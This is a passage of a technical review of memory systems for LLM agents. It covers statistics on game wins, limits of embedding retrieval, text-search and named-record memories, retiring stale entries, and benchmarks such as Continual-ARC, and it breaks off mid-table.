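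The fairer comparison for the skills is four wins against six, because part of the headline difference of three against six comes from the prompt. People, rather than the agent, wrote the best skills here. The summaries of earlier games, which did come from the agent's own play, added no wins.

Cheng and colleagues also gave the complete memory, built around Gemini's games, to two other models for five games each, a kind of swap missing from the Pokémon experiment. With the memory, Qwen 3.6 27B's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Neither model won a game with or without the memory, and both changes could be due to chance in so few games. If the pattern held up, it would mean that the same notes can help one model and hurt another.

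In a separate series, the difficulty rose after each win, and some agents could update their memory between games. Those agents reached levels 6 to 8, while agents that couldn't write anything new stopped at levels 2 to 4. This is the most encouraging result for memory in the study, but it shows only the highest level each series reached, not how often the agents won there.

Two other agents kept their whole transcript in the prompt, which grew to as many as 500,000 tokens. Each played five games and won none. They differed from AgenticSTS in many ways besides memory, and one lost partly because it kept sending invalid actions. AgenticSTS won three games even without any saved memory, so the skills can't explain the gap.

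### How many games would settle it

The archive contains 298 games, but they come from different experiments, and only the 50 in the table are relevant to the question about skills. Comparing three wins with six, Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.37, which means that if the memory had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear in about 37% of such experiments. For four wins against six, the figure is about 66%. With only ten games per version, three wins would have had to become nine to pass the usual 5% threshold, so the study could have detected only a very large effect.

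The usual way to choose a sample is to decide what difference would be worth finding, then ask how many games would reveal it most of the time. For two win rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of games needed for each version is approximately:

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The last column below is based on 80-minute games played one at a time.

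| True win rates | Games per version | Total playing time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 42 | 112 hours |
| 40% and 60% | 97 | 259 hours |
| 50% and 60% | 388 | 1,035 hours |

An exact test needs slightly more games than this. Detecting half the difference takes about four times as many games, because the difference is squared in the denominator. The 40% and 60% row applies to the skills, and the study had about a tenth of the games it needed.

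Researchers could use fewer games if they gave both versions the same random seeds, so that neither gets an easier set. They could also measure how far each game got, which carries more information than a win or a loss. *AlphaDefect* (2026) reports this measure for DemoEvolve, a system that used human demonstrations to improve an agent's harness. On seeds it had not used for tuning, DemoEvolve raised the average floor reached from 18.17 to 28.83.

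## Embedding stores: what similarity search finds and what it misses

The agents in the long games mostly found their notes by file name. This gets harder as the number of files grows, as it did for Sonnet 3.7 with 413 files. An agent searches an embedding store by meaning, so the notes don't need file names or sorting.

### Ranking by cosine similarity

The list of numbers that represents a text is called a vector. The store compares the vector of the agent's question, q, with the vector of each saved item, d, and ranks the items by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two:

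cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths, and dividing by it means only direction affects the score. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

Real embeddings usually have a thousand numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the agent in the two rooms has carried the key east and now asks "Where is the key?", which the model embeds as (1, 0). The store holds two notes, with invented vectors:

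| Note | Vector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: "The key is on the floor of the west room." | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.9 / √0.97 | 0.91 |
| Newer: "Picked up the key and went through the door." | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 / 1 | 0.80 |

The outdated note ranks first because its wording is closer to an answer. If the store returns only that note, the agent will act as if the key is in the west room. If it returns both notes with their step numbers, the agent can tell which is current. Returning more items is therefore a partial fix, but longer retrieved blocks led to worse decisions in the household tasks that Huang and colleagues tested.

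### What the score leaves out

Each saved item's score depends only on the question and that item. The old note scores 0.91 whether or not a newer note exists, so the ranking can't reflect which note came later unless the software adds that information separately.

Negation causes a related problem. "The door is locked" and "The door is unlocked" both match the query "Is the door locked?" well, since either could be the answer. An embedding model may well place the two statements some distance apart, but that distance doesn't indicate which one is true now.

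Similarity search can miss causes because they often share few words with their effects. If the agent asks why it can't get back to the west room, the line "the door is locked" is a close match but doesn't give the cause. The cause is in the line "walk through, you are in the east room", which doesn't mention a lock.

Finally, the store doesn't identify which facts belong together. To decide whether it can safely drop the key, the agent needs to know which room it is in, that the door relocks, and that only this key opens the door. The store scores each fact separately, so the top three results could all be restatements of the key's location.

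An embedding store is therefore a poor world model, because it doesn't give the current state and can't predict what an action will do. A log with keyword search is no better in this respect. An embedding store could still be a good index to a world model, meaning a good way to find the records from which a language model or a program works out the state and the rules. That claim needs different evidence, and whether embeddings are a worse index than the alternatives depends on what the agent is looking for.

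### How many sets of items a store can return

One limit on embeddings as an index is mathematical. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions (numbers per vector) a store needs so that every possible set of k items is the top k for some query. They required each item in the set to outscore every item outside it by at least 2γ.

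Under this requirement, the query vectors for two different sets must be at least 2γ apart. A ball of radius γ around each query vector therefore overlaps no other, and all the balls fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so there is room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ balls. A store of n items contains C(n, k) different sets of size k, which gives

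C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ, and so d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, each extra dimension multiplies the upper limit on the number of sets by 11. The minimum number of dimensions is then:

| Items in the store | Sets of 2 | Sets of 10 | Sets of 100 | Sets of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
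| 100,000,000 | 16 | 71 | 617 | 5,217 |

For most agents this isn't a serious constraint. A store of 10,000 notes that returns ten at a time needs at least 33 dimensions, and the embedding models in the study have between 1,024 and 4,096. The true requirement is higher than this minimum. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the test answers, covering every pair among 100 items took more than 18 dimensions, compared with a minimum of 4. But they estimate, extrapolating from these runs, that 1,024 dimensions could cover every pair among about four million items.

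Real embedding models fail much sooner. To show this, Weller and colleagues made LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short descriptions of people and the things they like. The questions are as simple as "Who likes apples?", and each has two right answers, drawn from the same 46 people in almost every possible pairing. The embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right answers into their top 100 results. When the store held only those 46 people, the best model still had fewer than 60% of the right answers in its top two, although 12 dimensions are enough in principle. Training a model on similar examples barely helped.

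The task was easy for other methods. BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight, was almost perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly with the 46 descriptions in its prompt.

The search is probably difficult because each description lists many unrelated things, and one vector has to be close to a question about any of them. An agent's records often have the same problem, since a screenshot or the output of a command can contain dozens of facts and the agent may later need only one. Splitting records into smaller pieces would give each vector less to represent, but it would also separate facts from their context. The results are from 2025, and newer embedding models may do better.

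### GrepMem: a complete log with text search

If word matching works so well, an agent might not need embeddings. PRO-LONG's searchable log already suggested this in ARC-AGI-3, and *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) tested the idea on recall and research tasks. In its system, GrepMem, the model summarizes its work when the context window fills up, then continues from the task and the summary. The harness saves every message and tool output in a plain text log, which the model can search with regular expressions (patterns such as `born in 19\d\d`) to get either the matching lines or a count of them.

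They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, separately with each of five memory strategies and a window of 32,768 tokens. The scores after training were:

| Strategy | What happens to old material | Exact values | Service logs | Research sessions | Past agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Stays in the window until it is full, then the run stops | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 26.6% |
| Masking | Placeholders replace old tool outputs | 20.7% | 6.6% | 34.8% | 44.9% |
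| SUPO | A summary replaces it | 13.9% | 6.6% | 38.1% | 45.2% |
| MemGPT | A summary replaces it, but the agent can search the originals | 99.9% | 50.0% | 39.9% | 45.4% |
| GrepMem | A summary replaces it, but the agent can search the originals with patterns | 97.4% | 95.3% | 46.9% | 46.1% |

The first two score columns come from ContextBench, in which the agent reads a stream of records up to 30 times as long as its context window before it gets any questions about them. GrepMem scored 95% to 97%, while the two lossy methods, masking and SUPO, scored at most 21%.

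None of the five memories used embeddings. The original MemGPT does, but Yang and colleagues' version searched its archive with BM25 and its past messages by matching plain text. Embeddings appeared only in the document search tool that every strategy shared in the research sessions. The large gap on ContextBench therefore shows the benefit of keeping the full record, but doesn't show that text search is better than embeddings.

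GrepMem and MemGPT both kept everything, so comparing them tests their search tools. They did about equally well at looking up exact values. Many questions about the service logs require counting the entries that meet a condition, which GrepMem can do with one pattern. MemGPT's search returns whole messages, five at a time, which probably explains most of its lower score. GrepMem used 29% as many tokens as MemGPT on ContextBench.

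In the research sessions, GrepMem's lead over SUPO after training is less convincing because SUPO got worse with training. Before training, SUPO scored 45.2% and GrepMem 40.9%. The trained GrepMem is only 1.7 points ahead of SUPO's untrained score.

The last column matters most for world models. Its questions come from the benchmark AMA-Bench and concern recorded runs of other agents. Many are about what caused an event or how the state changed. The complete log made almost no difference on these questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that summaries preserve this kind of information well enough, which would explain why searching the originals adds little. But every strategy got more than half of the questions wrong, which their suggestion doesn't explain. On questions that required a more abstract account of the state, the four strategies other than ReAct all scored between 30% and 32%.

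*Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) compares text search with embedding search on 116 LongMemEval questions about past conversations, using four harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. When the search results went straight into the context, text search was more accurate for every combination of harness and model. But the questions are about personal facts and explicit dates, which tend to contain words that an agent can guess and search for. The paper doesn't claim that text search is better in general.

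### Memex: looking up records by name

Agents' histories are full of near-duplicates, such as ten listings of the same folder or five slightly different versions of a function. *MEMEX(RL)* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that similarity search becomes ambiguous in such a store, because many items match a query about equally well. In the paper's system, Memex, the agent names each record when it clears its context. The full records go into a database, while the context keeps a short summary and a list of the names with descriptions. The agent can then fetch any record by name.

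In one example, the agent is fixing a bug in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. After six tool calls, its reasoning and the results take up about 5,400 tokens. The agent replaces them with a summary of about 300 tokens that lists six records. One record, `ctx_units_code_excerpt_002`, holds lines 140 to 206 of a source file, and its description identifies the inconsistent part of the code. To save an excerpt without retyping it, the model can quote a few words from the start, middle and end of the passage, and the software copies the passage exactly.

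Wang and colleagues use reinforcement learning to teach the model when to compress and how to name records. They report that the trained agent completed more tasks with a smaller working context. Looking up a record by name avoids the ambiguity of near-duplicates, but the model still has to anticipate what it will need, as it does when it writes notes. If a record's description omits a detail, the agent has little reason to open the record to find it.

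An exact copy can also become stale. After the agent fixes the bug in SymPy, the saved excerpt still shows the faulty code, and an agent that mistakes it for the current file could try to fix the same bug again.

### ActiveMem: memory the model can't read as text

Another approach is to save only vectors and train a network to use them. *ActiveMem* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores the agent's experience in a tree of vectors, each representing part of a task. A small network connects the tree to the language model, whose weights stay fixed.

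At each step, the system compares the language model's internal vector for the current situation with the branches of the tree. It starts at the root, moves to the branch with the highest cosine similarity, and repeats this until no branch is close enough. Then it averages the vectors along the path. The small network computes a few extra vectors from this average and the current situation, and places them in front of the model's input. These vectors don't correspond to words, but they influence what the model does next. The network also decides whether to add to the tree or update it. After each task, the software deletes branches that led to low rewards and merges near-duplicates.

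The tree is meant to keep procedures separate. In a flat store, a query about booking a flight can return steps for booking a hotel, because the texts are so similar. An agent that follows them will take steps that make sense for a hotel booking when the task is to book a flight.

With a small model, SmolLM3-3B, ActiveMem scored 73.3% on the household tasks of ALFWorld. The model scored 19.0% alone and 32.8% with MemoryBank, an earlier system that retrieves text. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's own weights gave 55.4%, and MemGen, an earlier system that also feeds the model learned vectors, gave 63.6%. ActiveMem's score fell to 64.4% when its network learned from examples instead of by reinforcement learning.

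These gains are large, but they don't show that vectors store a world better than text does, partly because ActiveMem was trained on the tasks and MemoryBank wasn't. ActiveMem also raised the same model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 16.2% to 80.6%, compared with 56.3% when the model was asked to reason step by step. Math problems have no rooms or hidden objects to track, so much of the benefit probably comes from the trained network steering the model's reasoning.

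ActiveMem still relies on cosine similarity. It also loses some of the order of events, because averaging the vectors for "unlock the door" and "walk through" gives the same result whichever comes first. Wu and colleagues argue that an item's depth in the tree captures the order, but the network receives only the average. Claude could compare its note about the Pokémon Center with a transcript and correct it, but a false belief in this tree would be much harder to find because nobody can read the vectors.

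### A linked wiki

When an answer depends on several facts, an agent can connect them in a wiki before anyone asks, as Claude did with legal documents. Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5 on 25 questions about company documents, according to *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for PyTorch users. The model met 61% of the grading criteria with search and such a wiki, and 53% with search alone. On another task, where finding a single document was usually enough, the wiki brought no clear benefit.

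With 25 questions, an eight-point difference is about two questions, so it could be luck. The pattern is still plausible, because links should help most when the answer is spread over several documents. Building the wiki and keeping it current takes extra computation, so whether the links are worth it depends on how often such questions come up.

### TEPA: retiring entries that stop being true

None of these methods deals with the outdated note about the key, which is still in the log and still matches the question. The outdated constants in the agents' ARC-AGI-3 scripts caused the same kind of error. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage outdated entries do and tested a way to retire them.

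The TEPA system labels each entry with a topic and a value, such as "state of the door" and "locked". Two entries conflict if they have the same topic but different values. An entry is active at first, and the agent can retrieve it. When enough evidence contradicts the entry, the system moves it to an archive that ordinary searches don't cover.

In the main experiment, an agent does 160 tasks in four phases of 40, and has to choose a tool that works for each task. Its saved experience is right at first. Then the correct choice begins to change without any announcement, and by the third phase it has fully reversed. Success rates in that phase, averaged over 50 runs, were:

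| Memory | Success after full reversal |
|---|---|
| None | 0.309 |
| Append-only: every entry stays active | 0.210 |
| Last write wins: a new success replaces the old entry | 0.210 |
| Clear the memory after a failure | 0.796 |
| TEPA | 0.950 |
| TEPA without retirement | 0.211 |

The agent with append-only memory did worse than an agent with no memory. Replacing old entries didn't help here because the version that did this saved only successes. The agent followed the old entry and failed, so it never had a success to replace that entry with. TEPA avoids this problem by counting failures as evidence against the entry.

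If s observations support an entry and f contradict it, TEPA estimates the chance that it still holds as

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA retires an entry if its estimated success rate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow, since an entry with ten past successes would need 25 contradictions to bring the estimate down to 11/37, just under 0.3. TEPA therefore also retires an entry if fewer than 34% of its recent outcomes were successes, once it has at least three. If it checks only the last three, two failures are enough. This fits the score of 0.950, which amounts to two lost tasks out of 40, mostly just after the reversal. The archive lets TEPA restore an entry if the old tool starts working again, as it does in the last phase.

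The experiment has two important limits. Simple programs made the decisions, and a language model might notice that two entries disagree. Also, one of the other methods, called "semantic retrieval", ranked entries by shared words rather than embeddings, and it also scored about 0.21. The results show that leaving false entries where a search can find them hurts performance, whatever kind of search it is.

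Zhou and colleagues also tested a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, on questions about facts that later statements override. It was right 89.0% of the time with TEPA and 58.3% with append-only memory. Replacing the old value also gave 89.0%, because here the text states each new fact outright. TEPA did poorly on harder questions. When the answer required combining several facts, it scored 4%, compared with 8% for append-only memory. With very long histories, it scored 0%, compared with 35%. In a separate test on users' changing preferences, retiring entries prevented the harm, but a version of TEPA that checks entries before activating them did no better overall than having no memory.

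Retiring an entry also requires some evidence against it. In the two-room example, the simulator would update the door as soon as the agent walked through, but TEPA would keep the note "the door is unlocked" active until the agent had tried the door and failed to open it, probably more than once.

### WorldLines: finding the event that changed the state

A household robot has this problem all the time, because people move things while it is in another room. *WorldLines* (Zhang, Su et al., 2026) simulates several days of life in such households. The robot sees some events, hears about others and misses the rest. It then must answer 310 questions and plan 21 tasks, using at most five retrieved records for each question.

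| Memory | Answer quality | Found a relevant session | Share of relevant events found | Plan quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObsMem | 0.713 | 0.879 | 0.537 | 0.684 |
| A-mem | 0.575 | 0.839 | 0.355 | 0.542 |
| Mem0 | 0.554 | 0.823 | 0.378 | 0.526 |
| GraphMem | 0.457 | 0.806 | 0.243 | 0.481 |
| MemoryOS | 0.312 | 0.452 | 0.085 | 0.337 |

Most of the systems usually found a relevant part of the history but missed many of the events the answer depended on. Part of the gap between the two columns exists because the first requires only one relevant session, while the second counts every event.

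In one case, a man named Bob has a weekend coffee routine at 08:30. One night, exhausted, he sets the timer to 04:00 by mistake, and the robot later corrects it to 07:00. The model was asked for the mistaken time and the corrected one. Mem0 retrieved the correction, but instead of the mistake it retrieved the weekend routine, which is also about Bob's coffee. The model answered 08:30 and 07:00 instead of 04:00 and 07:00.

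Zhang and colleagues' ObsMem keeps a separate history for each property of each object. The coffee timer's history lists all its values in order, and the latest is its current state. The system also records whether the robot saw a change or only heard about it, and marks a fact as uncertain when later events may have changed it out of sight. For questions about state, ObsMem checks this history first and uses embedding search only as a fallback. This design is much closer to the part of a world model that tracks state, with embeddings as one of its indexes.

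Zhang and colleagues tested ObsMem with parts removed on a subset of 62 questions. Removing the state histories lowered answer quality from 0.699 to 0.597. Removing the step in which a language model chooses which retrieved records to use together lowered it the most, to 0.435. Similarity search can't make that choice because it scores each record separately.

GraphMem links related items in a graph, so a search that finds one also returns its neighbors. Here it did worse than two systems without a graph, and its prompts were more than three times as long. However, Zhang and colleagues tested their own reimplementation of GraphMem, and Huang and colleagues found that a graph did best on questions about dialogue. The results may differ because a link between Bob and the timer is equally valid whatever time the timer shows. To track state, a graph also needs to record when each fact began and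 stopped being true.

ObsMem's lead may be smaller outside this benchmark, since the same team built both the system and the benchmark. ObsMem relies on data that names each object and lists who could see each event, information a real robot would have to work out from its cameras.

### Where embeddings are the better index

Text search fails when the agent's words differ from those in the record. Weller and colleagues tested this by replacing the items in the small version of LIMIT with synonyms, so that "glasses" became "spectacles". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for Qwen3's embedding model. BM25 had been almost perfect, but after the change it did worse than most of the embedding models. An agent searching its own log will often remember the wording it used, or can try several patterns. It has fewer clues to the wording when other people wrote the documents.

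Embeddings are also well suited to images, such as screenshots and photographs, which grep can't search. The agent could save a written description of each image, but a later search would find only what the description mentioned. An image embedding may capture details the description leaves out, although the limits on single vectors also apply to images.

Embeddings are also more useful in large collections, mainly because text search can return too many matches. In a log of a million lines, a search for "key" might return thousands, and GrepMem shows at most 30 at a time, starting with the oldest. Ranking by similarity at least puts the most likely candidates first. Speed is a smaller concern, since scanning a million short entries took about four milliseconds in a timing test by Zhou and colleagues. Embeddings can also narrow a large collection to a shortlist for a language model to read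 and choose from, as Gemini did without error on the 46 descriptions in LIMIT.

Adding timestamps to an embedding store deals with the outdated note in the first example. Suppose the store multiplies each similarity score by 0.99 for every step since the agent saved the item. If the old note is 100 steps old and the newer one is 10, the scores become 0.91 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.33 and 0.80 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.72, and the newer note ranks first.

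But the same formula ranks old rules too low even when they still hold. If the agent noted at step 3 that the door relocks, then at step 500 even a perfect match scores only 0.99⁴⁹⁷, or 0.007. In the test with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, preferring recent entries gave 51.0%, worse than keeping everything active. Age is a good guide only for things that change, and even there it matters less than whether a newer value exists for the same thing. In ObsMem's state histories, the latest value replaces earlier ones, however old it is. A rule should be judged by whether it still predicts what happens.

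## Does saved experience help when a task comes back?

In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) found that agents with the standard memory tools of three harnesses almost never benefited when a task came back, although the same agents did well once a prompt told them exactly what to save. Memory should help most on a repeated task, because the rule the agent worked out last time still holds and the agent only has to save it, find it again and apply it.

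The tasks are puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a simpler predecessor of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid of colored cells into another, for example by enlarging every cell into a block. The agent gets 25 puzzles eight times each, for a total of 200 instances. The input is new each time, so the agent can reuse a saved rule but not a saved answer.

The puzzles come in short bursts, with a median gap of five instances before one returns and a longest gap of 141. Every instance starts a new conversation, so the agent has only what it or the harness saved. The prompt includes a notice that puzzles return, and each puzzle has an ID under which the agent can file its notes.

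### What each instance costs

At the start of an instance, the agent sees an input grid and no examples. It can submit an answer, after which it learns only whether the answer is right. It can also request a demonstration, which shows the rule applied to another input. Each wrong answer or demonstration uses 1 unit of a 16-unit budget, with a limit of eight of each. An agent that never finds the answer is counted as using all 16 units, however few demonstrations it requested.

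Suppose the agent requests three demonstrations, submits one wrong answer and then the right one. This uses 4 units, or 25% of the budget. If it fails the next puzzle, it uses 100% of the budget for that one. It has then solved one of the two puzzles and used an average of 62.5% of the budget per puzzle.

An agent that is simply good at puzzles will also spend little, so Lenton and colleagues run every agent a second time and wipe its memory before each instance. They then calculate what share of the possible savings the memory achieved:

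L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*)

U is the average budget used with memory, and U₀ is the average with the memory wiped. U* is the budget an agent with perfect memory would use, which is the same as the wiped agent's the first time each puzzle appears and zero afterward. The difference between U₀ and U* is the learnable budget.

With no tools and no memory, GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive commercial model, used 29.1% of its budget at high reasoning effort. It used 21.7% when software stored the demonstrations it had bought and showed them again for free. This saved 7.4 of the 26.5 points that a perfect memory would have saved, so L = 7.4/26.5 = 0.28. The software sets a low standard for a memory system because it stores only examples, and the model has to work out the rule again each time.

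A second reference system, the program library, stores each puzzle's rule as a Python program. The model writes the program, and the software saves it if it reproduces every demonstration so far. When the puzzle returns, the software runs the saved program first. With GPT-6 Luna, the program library achieved 0.49 to 0.62 of the possible savings, depending on the reasoning effort.

### Three harnesses with their own memory

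Lenton and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna in three general agent harnesses: prime-agent, hermes-agent and OpenClaw. They tried each harness with its normal prompts, with a request after every instance to save anything that might help later, and with detailed instructions to write a program for each puzzle, test it, save it and run it when the puzzle came back.

The table shows the savings in points of the budget, across three levels of reasoning effort and three orderings of the same 200 instances. A negative number means the agent used more of the budget with memory than without it.

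| Harness | Normal prompts | Asked to save | Told to keep one program per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| prime-agent | −1.0 to −0.2 | 6.3 to 7.4 | 10.1 to 12.2 |
| hermes-agent | −3.2 to 1.7 | −2.7 to 8.0 | 7.6 to 13.3 |
| OpenClaw | 0.1 to 0.8 | 1.1 to 2.8 | 7.8 to 13.1 |

No harness saved more than 1.7 points with its normal prompts. The last column compares agents given the detailed instructions with agents given the same instructions but a wiped memory, so it shows what the saved programs added. In most cases the instructions also helped a little on their own, because an agent that tests its program on the demonstrations submits fewer wrong answers. On the main ordering, the saved programs achieved 0.17 to 0.62 of the possible savings.

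GPT-6 Luna could therefore write, find and use a good memory in all three harnesses, but it did not work out on its own what to save. A stronger model might, though it would have less to gain on these puzzles, since Claude Opus 5.5 solved 98.5% of a sample of them with a single answer after seeing three demonstrations. Without a saved rule, however, a model would still need those demonstrations each time the task came back.

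### Writing, finding and using a memory

The saved files show where each harness lost the rule. In prime-agent, an entry disappears at the end of the session unless the agent marks it as global. The prompt explained this, but GPT-6 Luna never marked an entry as global in 600 sessions, so every session began with an empty memory. In hermes-agent, the agent loaded saved skills on 524 of 525 returns, but the skills contained mostly general advice on how to approach a puzzle. None of the three harnesses kept the demonstrations that the agent had already obtained.

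The model matters as much as the harness. GLM-5.3 Flash, an open model, also used prime-agent with its normal prompts and saved 106 entries, including a rule in words for each of the 25 puzzles. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten models in three harnesses with several memory systems, and likewise found that models differ widely in how they use the same memory.

GLM's difficulty was finding the rules again. At the start of each session, prime-agent lists at most six saved entries, and it chooses them before the agent has received the puzzle. GLM returned 154 times to a puzzle for which it had saved a rule, and the list included that puzzle on only 40 of those returns:

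| | Returns | Demonstrations bought | Budget used | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The list included the puzzle's rule | 40 | 0.88 | 10.6% | 40 |
| The list did not include it | 114 | 2.11 | 23.7% | 108 |

When the rule was missing from the list, GLM spent about as much as it did with a wiped memory. It could have searched the store but searched or read it on only 43 of the 154 returns.

OpenClaw had the same problem more severely. When asked to save, GPT-6 Luna wrote between 47 and 84 notes in each run, and most of them included the name of a puzzle. But in the 329 returns to a puzzle covered by the logs, it opened a note about that puzzle only once. OpenClaw loads one main memory file at the start of a session, but the agent had never written to that file. A scheduled review can move notes into the main file, but only after the agent has searched for them several times, and the agent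 seldom searched.

Setup faults put two of the harnesses at somewhat of a disadvantage. OpenClaw's memory search did not work in the runs with normal prompts, and some of prime-agent's tools failed to load. Fixing these faults and rerunning the tests did not measurably improve the results.

An agent can also find the right memory but fail to use it. In another experiment, GLM went through the stream first and left tested programs for Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, along with instructions on where to look. In 22 of the last 50 instances, Qwen opened a correct program before it had bought any demonstrations. It solved only 14 of those 22 at no cost, although it just had to run the program and submit the output. In two of the other eight, it made a mistake while retyping the input grid.

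Lenton and colleagues then put all 71 of GLM's files, about 89,000 tokens, directly into Qwen's prompt. On a final test with new inputs for the same 25 puzzles, Qwen spent 64% less than it did with a wiped memory, compared with 34% less when it had to look for the files. This suggests that much of the loss came from Qwen not looking. When Qwen instead got a letter of advice of about 1,800 tokens, containing whatever GLM chose to include, it spent only 25% less.

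### Puzzles with notes that went worse

In one result, notes about specific puzzles appear to do harm. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Luna in hermes-agent had 41 files named for particular puzzles. On the 46 returns where it retrieved something that named the current puzzle, it solved 52% and used 72.7% of its budget, compared with 81% and 37.8% on the other 129 returns.

Puzzle difficulty, rather than the notes, may explain the agent's poor results. In hermes-agent, a background review writes notes only after the agent has made ten tool calls, and hard puzzles take more calls than easy ones. The agent would therefore have more notes on hard puzzles, and it would do badly on those puzzles with or without the notes.

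A rough calculation supports this. If the notes had caused the whole 34.9-point gap on the 46 returns, they would have raised average budget use over all 200 instances by 46 × 34.9/200, or about 8 points. The agent used 45.7% of its budget with memory and 43.8% with its memory wiped, a difference of 1.9 points that is well within the noise. Unless memory offset about 6 of those 8 points on the other instances, which is unlikely for general advice, most of the gap must come from the puzzles themselves.

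Some of the notes could still have been wrong and hurt the agent's results. The wiped agent played the same 46 instances, and if it also solved only about half of them, the notes did no harm. But Lenton and colleagues compare the 46 only with other returns in the same run.

GLM's 40 returns are better evidence about what a specific note does. In those returns, the agent spent less than half as much when the list included a rule for the puzzle. Because prime-agent picks its list before it knows the puzzle, it can't favor notes about hard puzzles when a hard puzzle comes up. The comparison is still imperfect, because a puzzle that GLM had written about several times was more likely to appear in the list. But the returns without a listed rule cost about the same as returns with a wiped memory, which suggests that they were fairly typical.

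### Notes compared with trained weights

Every method described so far leaves the model's weights unchanged. Lenton and colleagues also trained Qwen on the same stream with DAgger, a method in which a student learns from a teacher's corrections. Qwen played each instance itself, and GLM wrote the reply it would have given at each step Qwen reached. The training adjusted a set of added weights to make Qwen's replies more like GLM's.

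After the stream, the agents took two tests with no further learning. One had new inputs for the 25 puzzles they knew, and the other had 100 puzzles they had never seen. Savings are a share of what the same system uses with its memory wiped or its training undone.

| What Qwen carried over | Familiar puzzles | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes, normal prompts | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Its own notes, told to keep programs | 0.03 | −0.01 |
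| Program library | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| GLM's programs, which Qwen had to look up | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| All of GLM's files in the prompt | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 |

Training Qwen worked no better on familiar puzzles than giving it files it could not overlook, but only training helped much on new ones. Trained Qwen solved 47 to 52 of the 100 new puzzles in each of four attempts, while untrained Qwen solved 13 to 26.

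Part of this gain has little to do with working out the puzzles' rules. Untrained Qwen was bad at operating prime-agent and often failed to write a reply that the software could read. It solved 18 of the new puzzles in prime-agent and 31 in a plain loop with no tools. It also had poor habits. On 35% of instances, for example, it submitted an answer before seeing any demonstration, which trained Qwen never did. Giving untrained Qwen a page of playing advice fixed some of these habits and brought the number solved to between 22 and 33. Trained Qwen solved more than untrained Qwen did with either the plain loop or the advice, so it apparently also got better at working out rules.

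The comparison favors training in one respect, because training used far more information. GLM supplied 21,047 example replies, about 21 million tokens, which is 162 times what fits in Qwen's context window. Training took 263 GPU-hours and cost about $1,250, including GLM's replies. It also needed a stronger model to learn from. When Lenton and colleagues tried to train Qwen on the outcomes of its own games, it stopped improving after a few early wins.

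Saved code could in principle help with new puzzles too, since the rules of all the familiar puzzles combine functions from one library, which has 160 functions for operations such as shifting objects or filling cells. Lenton and colleagues therefore told GLM to save small functions that several puzzles could share. By the end, GLM's own library contained 75 functions, but 21 of its 25 programs just called one function that held the whole solution to one puzzle. Only one function was used in two programs. The agents in ARC-AGI-3 also seldom reused a script on a later level, though nobody had asked them to.

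Lenton and colleagues then gave GLM the real library functions behind the familiar puzzles. GLM used them in fewer than 10% of instances, and its spending did not fall. Even with the correct functions, an agent has to buy demonstrations to find out which rule a new puzzle follows, and these made up most of GLM's spending.

GLM's ordinary notes are a small exception to this pattern. Over three complete runs with many repeated tests, they saved about 8% on new puzzles (95% interval: 3% to 12%). So notes can contain generally useful information, at least for a stronger model than Qwen, but the effect was hard to detect.

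### A database that changes halfway

*Continual Learning Bench*, by Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), tests what happens when some rules change, unlike in Continual-ARC, where they never do. Its six tasks include poker, sales forecasting and work on an unfamiliar codebase. In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews whose tables and columns have uninformative names. A column called `vrf`, for instance, records whether a purchase was verified. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else.

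The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that remembers what `vrf` means can skip the queries needed to find out. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes the format of some columns. This makes notes about table names stale, but those about what the data describes may still be right.

The benchmark measures the benefit of memory much as Continual-ARC does, by running the same system with and without its history:

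gain = (score with history − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

If an agent saves 20% of its queries when it starts fresh and 60% with its history, and the highest possible score is 1, the gain is 0.4/0.8, or 50%. The best system reached 25.4% on average over the six tasks. This table gives the averages for systems that share a model, with 95% intervals where Asawa and colleagues report them:

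| What the agent keeps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
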